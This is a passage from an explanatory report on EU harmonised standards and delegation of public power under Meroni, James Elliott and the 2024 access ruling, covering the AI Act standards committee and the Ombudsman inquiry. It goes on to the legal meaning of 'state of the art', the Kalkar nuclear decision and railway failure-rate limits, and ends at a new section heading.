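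The Parliament approved the deal on 24 November 2026, according to Entrevue's *European Union*. Italpress' *Il Parlamento europeo dà il via libera a "Small mid cap"* reports 627 votes to 4 for the directive on digitalisation and common specifications, and 622 to 2 for the regulation. It adds that the Commission may use the new power only in exceptional circumstances. European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) notes that the agreement strengthens the system's safeguards. The Council still had to adopt the texts formally.

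The agreed wording meets the main criticism of the original proposal but leaves the Commission some discretion. Unlike the factual question of whether a standard is missing, deciding whether one is "insufficient" requires a judgment about how much protection the law demands, and the Commission will make that judgment first.

The package may also come too late for the problem it was meant to solve. Kommerskollegium recorded that the Commission presented common specifications as a measure to use until a wider reform of the standards system. Italpress reports that member states will have 24 months to turn the directive into national law and that the regulation will apply 30 months after it enters into force. If those periods cover common specifications too, the regulation's new powers could not be used before mid-2029. The Commission has meanwhile proposed the wider reform. The Brussels Times'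 *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that it would cut the average drafting time to four years and again clarify the use of common specifications.

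## Whether reliance on standards bodies delegates public power

Once the Commission cites a standard, a text that a private committee wrote helps to decide what inspectors may demand and which firms need an outside examiner. Critics of the New Approach say that the EU's institutions have no right to hand over that much power. Röhling's complaint about the Low Voltage Directive in 1972 was an early version of the objection. In full it runs:

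- EU institutions may not give wide discretion to outside bodies.
- The people who write harmonised standards exercise wide discretion.
- Standards that the Commission has cited have legal effect.
- The EU has therefore delegated public power that it had no right to delegate.

Defenders of the New Approach generally accept that there is a limit on delegating public power. They argue that standards committees make only technical choices because the legislator has already set the objective, that standards are voluntary, and that no standard has legal effect until the Commission chooses to cite it. The Court of Justice has not ruled on whether the system as a whole breaches the limit. Its judgments since 2016 have weakened the argument that standards are voluntary and made the defence depend more on the Commission's control.

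### The Meroni limit and its relaxation

The limit goes back to *Meroni v High Authority*, which the Court decided in June 1958 under the treaty on coal and steel. The High Authority, the executive of the Coal and Steel Community, had a scheme to even out the price of scrap iron by using steelmakers' contributions to subsidise expensive imported scrap. It left the running of the scheme to two bodies in Brussels set up under Belgian private law. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a demand for payment and won.

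The Court allowed the High Authority to delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court could check their use against objective criteria that the High Authority had set. The High Authority could not delegate discretion wide enough to amount to economic policy, because that would bring about "an actual transfer of responsibility". It also could not exempt the two bodies from duties that bound the High Authority itself, such as giving reasons for its decisions.

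For decades lawyers read the judgment as close to a ban on giving EU agencies real decisions to make. The Court relaxed that limit in January 2014, when it rejected Britain's challenge to the power of ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, to ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply) in an emergency. The Court upheld the power because the law defined when ESMA could act, required it to consult other authorities and made its bans temporary, and because courts could review them.

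This relaxation helps the standards bodies less than it might seem. The Court pointed out that the legislator had created ESMA as an EU body, whereas the bodies in Meroni were private. CEN and CENELEC are also private, as associations under Belgian law, and nobody can ask the Court to annul a standard as such. A challenger must contest a Commission act, such as the decision to cite the standard.

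A judgment of June 2024 gives more support to those who defend reliance on standards bodies. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, decided to sell Banco Popular to Santander for one euro, and the Commission endorsed the scheme the same day. The Court held that the scheme had binding legal effects only because of the endorsement. It linked this to Meroni, since the Commission had to take responsibility for the discretionary choices. Citation of a standard looks similar, but the comparison holds only if the Commission examines the choices in the standard before citing it.

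### Voluntary standards before the courts

Manufacturers commit no offence by ignoring an ordinary harmonised standard, so for many products reliance on standards bodies does not legally delegate public power. Construction products are one exception. Since 2013, their makers have had to declare performance according to the harmonised standard wherever one covers the product.

The Court has also considered the practical effect of voluntary standards. In *Fra.bo* (2012), an Italian maker of copper pipe fittings had lost its certificate from DVGW, a private German association for gas and water, after DVGW added a new test. German law presumed that certified fittings complied with the rules, and hardly anyone in Germany bought uncertified ones. The Court held that the Treaty's rules on free movement of goods applied to DVGW because it controlled access to the market in practice. Although the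 case concerned trade barriers and a national certificate rather than delegation and a harmonised standard, its reasoning carries over easily to a press maker who can avoid a notified body only by following the standard.

### Cracked floors in Dublin

*James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016) concerned a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin, that James Elliott had built on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked, and the Irish High Court found that the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that had swollen under the building. James Elliott repaired the damage and sued Irish Asphalt for breach of contract. The parties disagreed, among other things, about whether the stone met the Irish version of EN 13242, a harmonised standard for such material, and how to prove it.

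Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had jurisdiction to interpret EN 13242, a harmonised standard that CEN, a private organisation, had drafted. That jurisdiction covers only EU law. The Court held that it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law" once the Commission has published its reference. Although CEN drafted EN 13242, the essential requirements governed the work, and the Commission "initiated, managed and monitored" it and decided whether to publish the reference.

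The Court was more cautious about the contract itself. It held that the standard did not bind the Irish judges in deciding whether Irish Asphalt had breached the contract, and that they could accept evidence from tests other than those in the standard. The presumption of conformity also did not determine whether the stone was of merchantable quality under Irish sales law.

The ruling gave both sides some support, because the Court confirmed that a cited standard has legal effect but relied in its reasons on the Commission's control over the process. The advocate general, who advises the Court before it rules, had been more direct, calling harmonised standards a controlled delegation of legislative power to a private body.

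### Free access to toy standards

Two non-profit organisations that campaign for open access to law, Public.Resource.Org in California and Right to Know in Ireland, brought the next big case. In 2018 they asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on the chemical safety of toys and one on testing coated items for nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the refusal in 2021.

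On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal. It relied on James Elliott, which treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and reasoned that people must be able to read them to know their rights and duties. A parent or consumer group, for example, may need the text to check whether a toy complies. The Court therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure. It also noted that EU chemicals law made the nickel test compulsory. Its advocate general had argued that harmonised standards should have no copyright protection, but the Court did not decide that point.

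The judgment threatened the standards bodies' income from sales and led to the dispute with ISO and IEC that has delayed new harmonised standards. It also weakened the defence that standards are voluntary. A firm may still ignore a standard, but the Court no longer treats the text as a private product that the public can be made to buy.

### The German opinion and its critics

In August 2020, between the two judgments, the German economics ministry published a legal opinion it had commissioned from the law firm Redeker Sellner Dahs. Industry was complaining that the Commission had reacted to James Elliott by checking standards too strictly, which had slowed their citation. The firm argued that the Court had settled only who may interpret harmonised standards. In its view, CEN and CENELEC do private work on their own account, the EU has transferred no public power to them, and Meroni does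 not apply. The firm concluded that the Commission had no duty to examine every technical detail and no right to dictate a standard's content through its requests.

Several legal scholars read the same developments the other way. Harm Schepel wrote in 2013 that harmonised standards were undergoing "juridification", or gradually turning into law. Carlo Colombo and Mariolina Eliantonio argued in 2017 that the James Elliott judgment confirmed this but left open who may take part in writing standards and who can challenge them in court. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested in 2021 that the real rule-making under the draft AI Act would take place in the standards committees.

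The two sides disagree mainly about what counts as delegation. The German firm is right that CEN issues no orders and that standards bodies wrote standards long before the EU asked them to. If delegation requires a body to take decisions that bind people, as the scrap agencies did, there is none here. But the 2024 judgment is hard to reconcile with the firm's narrow reading of James Elliott, because the Court relied on the standards' status as EU law to give the public a right of access to them, and that right has nothing to do with who interprets them. The EU also requests harmonised standards, sets deadlines for them and helps fund the bodies that write them, so "private work" describes only part of the relationship.

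### How much the legislator has decided

Standards committees make only technical choices under some laws but not others. The limit on lead in toys is the kind of criterion that Meroni requires, because a court can check a committee's test method against it. The Cyber Resilience Act's "appropriate" level of cybersecurity is not such a criterion, and machinery law falls somewhere in between.

The European Commission's checklist for reviewing standards contains two conditions that can conflict. According to the Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, a standard should not interpret legal requirements and should leave no room for arbitrary choices. A committee can meet both conditions when the legal requirement is precise. When the law requires only what is "appropriate", the committee must either interpret the word or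 leave the choice to whoever uses the standard.

In Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene*, a Romanian news report, Stéphane Séjourné, the Commission vice-president responsible for industry, calls standards strategic as well as technical because whoever sets them shapes future technologies, products and markets. He was talking about competition with other powers rather than the limits on delegation, but his remark is in tension with the idea that standards writers have nothing politically important left to decide.

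### What the Commission checks

If committees do exercise discretion, the defence has to rest on the European Commission's oversight. In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted that James Elliott obliges it to monitor standards work in detail and to check the final drafts. It listed what it had done since the judgment, including introducing a new template for its requests, issuing guidance for officials who verify standards, and citing standards in the legislation series of the Official Journal instead of the notices series. It also listed its guide to standardisation requests, although that dates from 2015, a year before the judgment.

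The Commission is supervising the AI standards more closely than usual. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for them, JTC 21, in June 2021. Seven Commission officials are registered there as counsellors, who attend meetings and explain the law but cannot vote or draft. Five of them come from the AI Office unit that supervises the AI Act. The Commission also decided to assess these standards with its own staff instead of outside consultants.

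The Commission has examined the content of standards rather than simply approving them. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The Commission also judged ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, unsuitable for the AI Act's rules on quality management because it uses a different concept of risk.

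The Commission describes its powers in two ways that are hard to reconcile. It says it will assess whether the standards guarantee a level of protection that meets the law. It also says it may not interfere with their technical content, provided that the procedure was lawful and the text matches the essential requirements. Unless the law sets a clear level of protection, an official can hardly assess the standards without interfering with their technical content.

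A thorough review would best answer the Meroni objection, because the Commission would then make the contested choices its own. But it would cause delay, which German industry complained about, and require officials who know the subject as well as the committee does. A light review would be faster but would leave the choices with the committee.

### Who writes the AI standards

If the Commission leaves JTC 21 any discretion, it matters who sits on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that most of the people on it came from companies and consultancies. The group later complained to the Ombudsman that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies".

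The European Commission replied with a survey, launched in March 2025 by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This seems to contradict the Observatory's count, but the difference may come mostly from how each count treats consultants. A self-employed consultant with industry clients could appear as an independent in one and as a business representative in the other. The Observatory wanted consultants to disclose their clients for this reason.

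Nobody outside the committee can easily settle the question. The Commission holds no official statistics, and the membership list on the committee's online platform names only the national standards body that appointed each expert. The code of conduct also forbids participants who use information from meetings to reveal who else took part, or on whose behalf, without that person's consent.

Headcounts are a rough guide to influence, because national bodies rather than individual experts cast the formal votes, and someone whose employer pays for the work can attend many more meetings than a volunteer. Public-interest organisations have some influence in the committee. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, the consumers' organisation, has experts in every working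 group, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness task group. ECOS mostly follows the work.

These organisations depend on EU money. The Commission gives ANEC an average of about €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000, ETUC €366,000 and Small Business Standards €1.65 million. This funding has grown, but it has to cover standards in every field, and the Commission concedes that the organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

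The Commission considers a strong industry presence reasonable because translating law into specifications takes technical expertise and firms are the main users of those specifications. This argument is good when a committee is choosing a test method but weaker when it is deciding how much protection people get, because the firms on the committee would pay for stricter protection.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

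Corporate Europe Observatory asked that the Commission apply rules like those for its own expert groups, which cover balanced membership, conflicts of interest and publication of documents. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025) records that the organisation complained on 16 July 2025 and that the Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September. According to the Ombudsman's opening letter, the Commission had earlier told Corporate Europe Observatory that it could not publish the committee's minutes because of data protection and copyright.

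In its reply, the European Commission refused to adopt the expert-group rules because they require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would shut out every company that provides AI systems. This is a fair objection to the conflict-of-interest rule, but the Observatory also asked for the publication of affiliations and minutes, which would exclude no one. The Commission's only response to that request was that the effect on the standards bodies' business model would have to be assessed.

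The Commission also argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes, and that releasing them would harm CEN's and CENELEC's commercial interests. In August 2025 it had told the Observatory that the department in charge neither received the minutes directly nor held documents showing the experts' affiliations, but it also said in that reply that five officials can log in to the committee's folders. It is unclear under the rules on public access whether an official who can read a document on someone else's platform "holds" it. The Observatory had the right to ask the Commission to reconsider but did not.

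In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that the Court had ruled on finished standards but had taken no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. She asked which legal instruments the Commission could use to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

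The Commission has cited the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286:2026 on quality management for providers of high-risk systems. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's news digest, dates the citation to 14 October 2026. Under *James Elliott*, the standard is now part of EU law, but the records of how the committee arrived at it are on a closed platform.

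The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission to improve transparency around the development of the AI standards. The request also concerns the conduct of the standards organisations, which are private bodies outside her remit. An Ombudsman cannot order an institution to do anything, so the request's effect will depend on the Commission, and on whether new legislation gives the Commission firmer powers over the standards bodies.

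### The proposal of October 2026

That legislation may be on its way. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. According to The Brussels Times, it would:

- set clearer deadlines for the standards that the Commission requests;
- clarify when the Commission may use common specifications as a back-up;
- allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system, and let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised;
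- let firms use interim results to support conformity before a full standard is ready;
- oblige European and national standards bodies to ensure participation by small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities, and to meet new transparency and accountability requirements;
- give the public free access to harmonised standards through dedicated repositories.

Free access would extend the 2024 judgment to all cited standards. Gândul reports that the Commission expects the whole reform to save companies about €300 million a year. By writing the Court's rulings into legislation, the Commission would accept that cited standards have legal effect. It would then be harder to defend the system on the ground that the standards are voluntary.

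Common specifications and deadlines make the Commission less dependent on standards committees. If a committee is late or its standard gives too little protection, the Commission can write its own text, so citing a standard becomes more of a choice. The new duties on participation and transparency meet much of what Corporate Europe Observatory asked for, at least in outline. They would not remove a Meroni problem, however, because the Court's concern in 1958 was whether the High Authority had kept responsibility for the choices, and a balanced committee would still be private.

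Outside specifications and interim results could make the objection stronger. Firms could use texts from more private organisations to help show compliance, perhaps before the usual public enquiry and vote. Calea Europeană reports that outside specifications would be subject to defined conditions and safeguards, and the strength of the objection depends heavily on what these are. Interim results would also weaken the Commission's argument about secrecy, because a document that helps a firm prove compliance is more than a draft without legal consequences.

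Some users will welcome the wider choice. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology. The Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal and may change it.

None of the announced measures would make legislators write more precise essential requirements. A committee interpreting the word "appropriate" would have as much discretion under the new regulation as it has now, though it would face more scrutiny and have less time to finish.

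## State of the art: the term that connects the law to the standards

When an essential requirement asks only for an "appropriate" result, the committee drafting a standard and the inspector checking a product both need a benchmark. EU product law often refers them to the state of the art. Legislators use the term for how good a manufacturer's solution must be, while standards bodies use it for what they are trying to record in their standards.

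The standards bodies define state of the art in EN 45020, a European standard of general vocabulary with the same text as ISO/IEC Guide 2. The term means the "developed stage of technical capability at a given time" for products, processes and services, based on the relevant consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. "At a given time" ties the term to a date. "Capability" covers what engineers can do, even if many firms do less. "Consolidated" excludes laboratory results that nobody has confirmed. The definition does not mention safety, and it applies to a loudspeaker as well as a press guard.

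EN 45020 separately defines an acknowledged rule of technology as a technical provision that most representative experts accept as reflecting the state of the art. A document that the interested parties have drawn up by consultation and consensus counts as such a rule at the time of its approval. A harmonised standard therefore records what most experts accepted when it was approved. In law, "state of the art" usually means the capability that exists when the manufacturer makes or sells the product. A standard that nobody revises can therefore fall behind the state of the art in the legal sense.

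### Three steps in German law

German safety law has long used three formulas of increasing strictness. Peter Marburger, a law professor at Trier, and Ernst Benda, then president of the Federal Constitutional Court, each set them out in a lecture, Marburger in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem* (1981) and Benda in *Technische Risiken und Recht* (Benda, Joschek et al., 1981).

| Formula | What an inspector has to find out | Field of German law |
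| --- | --- | --- |
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Which methods practitioners regard as proven | Machine safety |
| State of the art | Which solutions protect best on the latest knowledge, even if few firms use them yet | Air pollution and noise |
| State of science and technology | Which precautions the latest research shows to be necessary, even if engineers cannot yet build them | Nuclear plants |

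The three terms would place different demands on the maker of a hand-fed power press. Under the generally accepted rules, the maker may fit any guard or light curtain that the trade regards as proven, and the inspector only has to establish what the trade thinks. If a few firms have developed a camera system that also detects a hand reaching in from the side, and it has worked in trials, then under the state of the art the maker has to match that protection, although hardly any press in use has it. If researchers then show in repeated experiments that flickering workshop lamps can blind both the camera and the curtain, and nobody has a remedy, then under the state of science and technology the maker may not sell the press until someone finds one.

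According to Marburger, authorities applying the highest step must consider an outsider's findings as well as the prevailing opinion, but only if experiments have tested those findings. If untested findings counted, the step meant to give the most safety would allow more error than the two below it.

The EN 45020 definition falls between the first and third steps but does not exactly match the second. It is above the first because it does not require general acceptance, and well below the third because it emphasises consolidated findings and experience. English versions of German nuclear law often translate the third formula as "state of the art of science and technology", so readers have to check which duty a text means when it uses the term "state of the art".

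### What the term does in machinery and medical device law

Duties tied to the state of the art can become stricter without new legislation. Under the Machinery Directive of 2006, a manufacturer whose machine has a type-examination certificate from a notified body must have the certificate reviewed every five years. The body renews the certificate only if it remains valid in light of the state of the art. A design that passed the first time can therefore fail a later review.

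The state of the art also limits what authorities can demand. The essential requirements are mandatory under both the 2006 directive and the regulation that replaces it. But if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet their objectives, the manufacturer must design the machine to approach them "as far as possible". A chain saw, for example, cannot have a fully enclosed chain, because the chain has to reach the wood. Its maker fits a hand guard and a chain brake, which reduce the risk to the user but do not remove it.

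This limit also depends on cost. The directive's recitals call for applying the requirements "with discernment", taking account of technical and economic needs as well as the state of the art. The Commission's guide to the directive interprets the state of the art as the most effective technical means available at a reasonable cost, given the cost of the machine and the risk to be reduced. The Commission does not expect manufacturers to use solutions still at the research stage. A firm producing a series of machines to one design has to improve the design when better means become affordable, but it gets time to do so.

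The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 instead refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Taking this into account, a device's risks must be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to the patient, and compatible with a high level of protection. The words "generally acknowledged" move the duty towards the lowest step of the German ladder. According to EU guidance on clinical evidence, the term does not necessarily mean the most technologically advanced solution. Doctors have good reason for this caution, because some metal-on-metal hip implants that looked like an advance in the 2000s failed early in many patients. One large manufacturer recalled its model in 2010.

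Under medical device law, a manufacturer whose implant is as good as any other on the market must also show that its benefits to patients outweigh its risks. Under machinery law, by contrast, a product may miss the objective if the state of the art makes it unattainable. The AI Act adopts the phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art" for high-risk systems, while the Code of Practice for the most capable general-purpose models treats the state of the art as going beyond best practice.

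Finally, the term lets authorities judge the standard itself, because they can tell whether a standard is outdated only by comparing it with what engineers can now do. In medical device law, guidance that the national authorities and the Commission agreed in 2021 treats the latest edition of a standard as reflecting the state of the art, whether or not the Commission has cited it. A manufacturer that follows an older edition because the Commission has cited it may therefore still have to explain to its notified body why it has not followed the newer one.

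### A cited standard that has fallen behind

Suppose the cited standard for power presses accepts a light curtain that does not detect a hand already behind the beam. Since the committee finished the standard, most makers have added a second sensor that does, at little cost. One firm still sells presses without the second sensor, on the grounds that it has followed the standard in every detail.

The firm keeps its presumption of conformity even as technology improves. An inspector can challenge the press by showing that the curtain no longer meets the essential requirement on moving parts as well as the state of the art allows, but the firm can reply that the Commission has accepted the standard as meeting that requirement. A government that wants to settle the matter for all presses has to lodge a formal objection, as Germany did over the view from excavators. If the Commission then withdraws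 the reference, it usually sets a later date for the withdrawal to take effect, so that other makers have time to change their designs.

The delay results partly from public control. Benda compared several ways of linking a statute to technical rules. If a statute refers to one fixed edition, the legislator knows what it has approved, but the text becomes outdated. If it refers to whatever edition is current, it stays up to date, but most German lawyers thought this unconstitutional because it hands law-making power to a private body. He saw clear advantages in a rebuttable presumption, which leaves courts free to review the rules. EU law combines this presumption with references to fixed editions, which keeps the Commission in control but means the text will become outdated.

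Benda also saw a danger in the presumption. Expert bodies' rules largely determine in practice what counts as the state of the art, so they can freeze it. An inspector who looks up the state of the art in the standard will never find the standard outdated. The inspector in the press case has to consult other sources, such as competitors' machines, accident reports and published research.

Market surveillance authorities can act without finding a breach, but they have to show that the press is dangerous. Under Article 19 of Regulation 2019/1020, they may not conclude that a product presents a serious risk merely because a higher level of safety is feasible or because safer products are available. It is therefore not enough to show that other makers fit a second sensor. The authority needs evidence about the hazard itself, such as injuries behind the curtain and an estimate of how often they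 happen. With that evidence it can require the firm to change or withdraw the press; otherwise the old design stays on the market until somebody changes the standard.

Product liability applies after a product has caused harm, such as when an operator loses a finger in a press. Directive 2024/2853, the new EU law on liability for defective products, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats a product as defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A better product on the market does not by itself make an older one defective. But if nearly all other presses stop when they detect a hand behind the beam, judges can consider that when deciding what users may expect, and they do not have to treat the standard as decisive.

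The firm has two possible defences. The first is that the defect is due to compliance with legal requirements, but this will hardly help, because the standard was voluntary and did not prevent the firm from adding a sensor. The second is the development-risk defence, for which the firm must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the press reached the market or while the firm still controlled it. The period of control matters mainly for products that the manufacturer keeps updating.

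This defence depends on whether anyone could have known of the defect, whereas the state of the art concerns what engineers could have built. A hazard can be well known long before a remedy exists. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the Court of Justice interpreted the same words in the earlier 1985 directive as referring to the most advanced accessible knowledge, not the industry's usual practice. That standard is close to the top of the German ladder. The press maker's defence would fail, because its competitors knew of the hazard and fitted the sensor for that reason. Member states may exclude the defence for particular kinds of product where the public interest justifies it.

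Liability gives the firm a reason to stay ahead of the standard, but it does not replace a level of safety set by law. Marburger pointed out that paying compensation is often cheaper than preventing the damage, because many defects never injure anyone. A firm that considered only its costs would stop improving its product once the next improvement cost more than the claims it would prevent. Marburger also argued that liability alone could not fulfil the state's duty to protect life, because compensation treats life and health as sums of money.

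### The Kalkar decision

The fullest judicial defence of open technical terms comes from German nuclear law. The Atomic Energy Act allows a licence only if the applicant has taken the precautions against damage that are necessary according to the state of science and technology. On 18 December 1972 the authorities issued the first partial construction permit for the SNR-300 at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. It was a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fissile fuel, as plutonium, than it uses. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site went to court.

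The first court dismissed the claim. The higher administrative court of North Rhine-Westphalia thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for breeders, given the dangers of plutonium, and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court. According to an abstract of the case, *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), the objection was that the Act breached the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law by allowing authorities to license such reactors. Critics later made much the same complaint about the New Approach, except that the Atomic Energy Act had given the power to public authorities.

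In *Kalkar Case 1*, decided on 8 August 1978, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act. It held that only parliament could decide whether the country should use nuclear energy, because the decision so deeply affects citizens' freedom, equality and living conditions. Parliament also had to set the basic conditions for a licence. The court found that parliament had done both in the Act. Parliament did not need to declare that it accepted the particular risks of breeder reactors, since it bore political responsibility for the consequences anyway.

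If new developments cast doubt on the original decision, the constitution may oblige parliament to examine it again. The judges saw no breach of this duty in 1978, because Kalkar was a prototype and parliament would not decide on large-scale use until the 1990s at the earliest. Nobody could yet know whether the technology would prove useful or harmful, and the judges found no legal criteria for replacing the politicians' assessment with their own. Citizens might still be able to enforce the duty. Benda mentioned a 1981 decision on aircraft noise at Düsseldorf in which the court considered it possible to complain directly about a legislature's failure to act, although the residents lost.

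The judges acknowledged that when parliament uses an open technical term, it passes difficult work to the authorities and, if someone sues, to the courts, which have to make up for a "regulatory deficit". They accepted this because fixed statutory rules would tie protection to what was known when parliament passed them, which would be "regression at the expense of safety". Under the open formula, the authorities have to apply the latest findings each time they decide on a licence, which the judges called a dynamic protection of fundamental rights. They also thought the executive was better equipped than parliament to keep adjusting safety measures.

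This reasoning assumes that a competent authority examines each plant before it operates and can refuse a licence. Most products under the New Approach are not examined this way. If only the manufacturer applies an open term before the sale, its flexibility helps the manufacturer at least as much as the people the law protects. Kalkar is therefore a strong argument for open terms in a licensing system, but a much weaker one where firms interpret the terms themselves.

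In a passage that Benda quoted, the judges also held that the applicant must take whatever precautions the latest scientific findings show to be necessary. This duty is not limited to what is currently feasible, and if engineers cannot yet achieve the precautions, the authority may not grant the licence. Machinery law, by contrast, allows a maker to approach an objective without fully meeting it when the state of the art makes meeting it impossible.

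### Residual risk

The Act permits no residual damage from building or running a plant, but it allows a licence even when nobody can rule out future damage with absolute certainty. The judges held that demanding such certainty would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and prohibit almost every use of technology that needs the state's permission.

But they required the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, and lower still the worse the harm would be. *Constitution and Laws*, a page by the German environment ministry (BMUV), quotes the resulting test, under which an authority may grant a licence only if the state of science and technology shows that damage to life, health and property is "practically ruled out". Uncertainty beyond this threshold of practical reason is inescapable, and all citizens have to bear it as a socially acceptable burden.

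The judges gave no figure for "practically ruled out" in their decision. Parliament had decided to have nuclear power, but under the Act, as they read it, the executive decides which risks are acceptable. According to a legal brief published by IPPNW, a physicians' campaign group, the Federal Administrative Court relied on Kalkar in a 1985 case about a reactor planned at Wyhl, when it held that judges may not replace the executive's evaluation of scientific disputes with their own.

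Marburger thought the court's test could not be taken literally. If the duty to take precautions ended only at the limits of human knowledge, it would never end, because engineers can improve almost any safety system if money does not matter. He therefore read a test of proportionality into it. On his reading, costs are irrelevant where there is clear danger, and safety takes priority in case of doubt, but once an accident is sufficiently improbable, an operator need not pay for further measures that cost far more than they are worth. He said that whether "sufficiently" means one accident in 100,000 years of operating a plant or one in ten million is a value judgement that measurement cannot settle. Benda considered it constitutionally defensible to take account of cost in this way, but insisted that cost must not decide whether a precaution is scientifically necessary.

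The decision does not stop parliament from lowering the risk it accepts. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, parliament set earlier closing dates for German reactors, and the operators complained that this violated their property rights. On 6 December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the law, according to the summary in OGEL's *E.ON Kernkraft GmbH, RWE Power AG, Kernkraftwerk Krümmel GmbH & Co. oHG* (2016). The judges allowed parliament to speed up the closures because of the accident, even though it had no new findings about the hazards of German plants. The public had become less willing to live with the remaining risk, although the state of science and technology had not changed. The Kalkar reactor's builders finished it in the mid-1980s, but it never went into operation.

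### When the best available protection is not enough

The main weakness of the state of the art as a legal measure is that it describes what engineers can achieve, which may not be safe enough. Whether it is depends on how bad the harm would be, who would suffer it and what people gain in return. Even the best chain saw on the market injures people, but society accepts this because the harm falls mostly on the user, one accident at a time, and because there is often no better way to fell a tree.

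Some products could kill thousands of people in one accident. If the maker of such a product had done everything the state of the art allowed and still fell short of the safety objective, a clause like the one in machinery law would let it sell the product, while under the Kalkar test an authority would have to refuse. Basing the state of the art on more recent findings would not correct this weakness in the machinery clause, but legislators can do so by adding a second test, as they did for medical devices by requiring that risks be weighed against benefits.

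The weakness matters most in young fields, where science, technology and experience have produced few consolidated findings. There, an inspector can demand little under the definition in EN 45020, however great the possible harm. The firms that build the products also gain much of the early experience, so what counts as achievable depends heavily on how much they have chosen to invest in safety. Marburger derived a stricter rule from the state's duty to protect life: the state may not permit a new technology until people can sufficiently control its risks. A licensing authority can apply this rule by refusing a licence, but most products under the New Approach do not need one.

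## Acceptable risk: who sets the level of safety in practice

How often a protective device may fail before the product is too dangerous to sell depends on the acceptable risk, the level of risk that a decision-maker treats as low enough to proceed (some standards say "tolerable risk"). An inspector cannot work this out from the state of the art, which covers only how well the device can work. In EU product law, the decision-maker varies by field. The Commission has written a failure rate into a railway regulation, and a standards committee has written one into a standard for machine controls. Medical device makers largely set their own criteria, and national governments decide how safe buildings must be.

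### Railways: a failure rate in the law

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out a common method for judging whether a technical or organisational change to a railway is safe enough. The company that wants to make the change, called the proposer, has to identify the hazards and show that it controls each one. It can show this by following recognised codes of practice, by comparing the new system with a similar one already accepted as safe, or by estimating the risk explicitly.

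A proposer that estimates a risk needs to know when the result is low enough. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) added two limits on failure rates to the method. A function may fail at most once in a billion operating hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) if its failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, which typically affects many people and kills several. The limit is once in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) if the failure could lead directly to an accident that typically affects very few people and kills at least one. "Directly" means that no other failure has to happen first. Once the proposer has shown that the function meets its limit, the proposer does not have to reduce the associated risk further, even if it could do so cheaply.

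Suppose 10,000 trains each run 5,000 hours a year and depend on the same function, such as the one that applies the brakes before a red signal. Together they run 50 million hours a year, so a function that just meets the stricter limit would fail about once in 20 years across the fleet. If each train had twenty such functions, one of them would fail somewhere about once a year. The limit applies to each function separately, and the regulation forbids using it as an overall target for a country's railway.

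The figures also apply only to electrical, electronic and programmable systems, not to purely mechanical ones. Even in those systems, they leave out mistakes in the design or software, which recur whenever the same conditions arise and whose frequency testing can hardly establish. The proposer must control such faults through safety and quality processes that match the target and follow "commonly acknowledged relevant standards". Standards committees therefore still decide how much software checking is enough for a function that may fail only once in a billion hours.

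A public authority set the figures, but it was the Commission rather than the Parliament and the Council. The Commission adopted them on a recommendation from the European Railway Agency, after a committee of national officials had given its opinion. It wanted member states to recognise each other's approvals of trains and equipment, and it had to check that the new figures would at least maintain existing railway safety. A member state can demand a stricter figure through a notified national rule if it needs one to preserve its own level of safety. A proposer can use a looser figure for a specific hazard if it shows that the member state's level of safety will not fall. Because the Commission used existing railway safety as its benchmark, it did not have to decide afresh how many deaths were acceptable.

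### Machine controls: a failure rate in a standard

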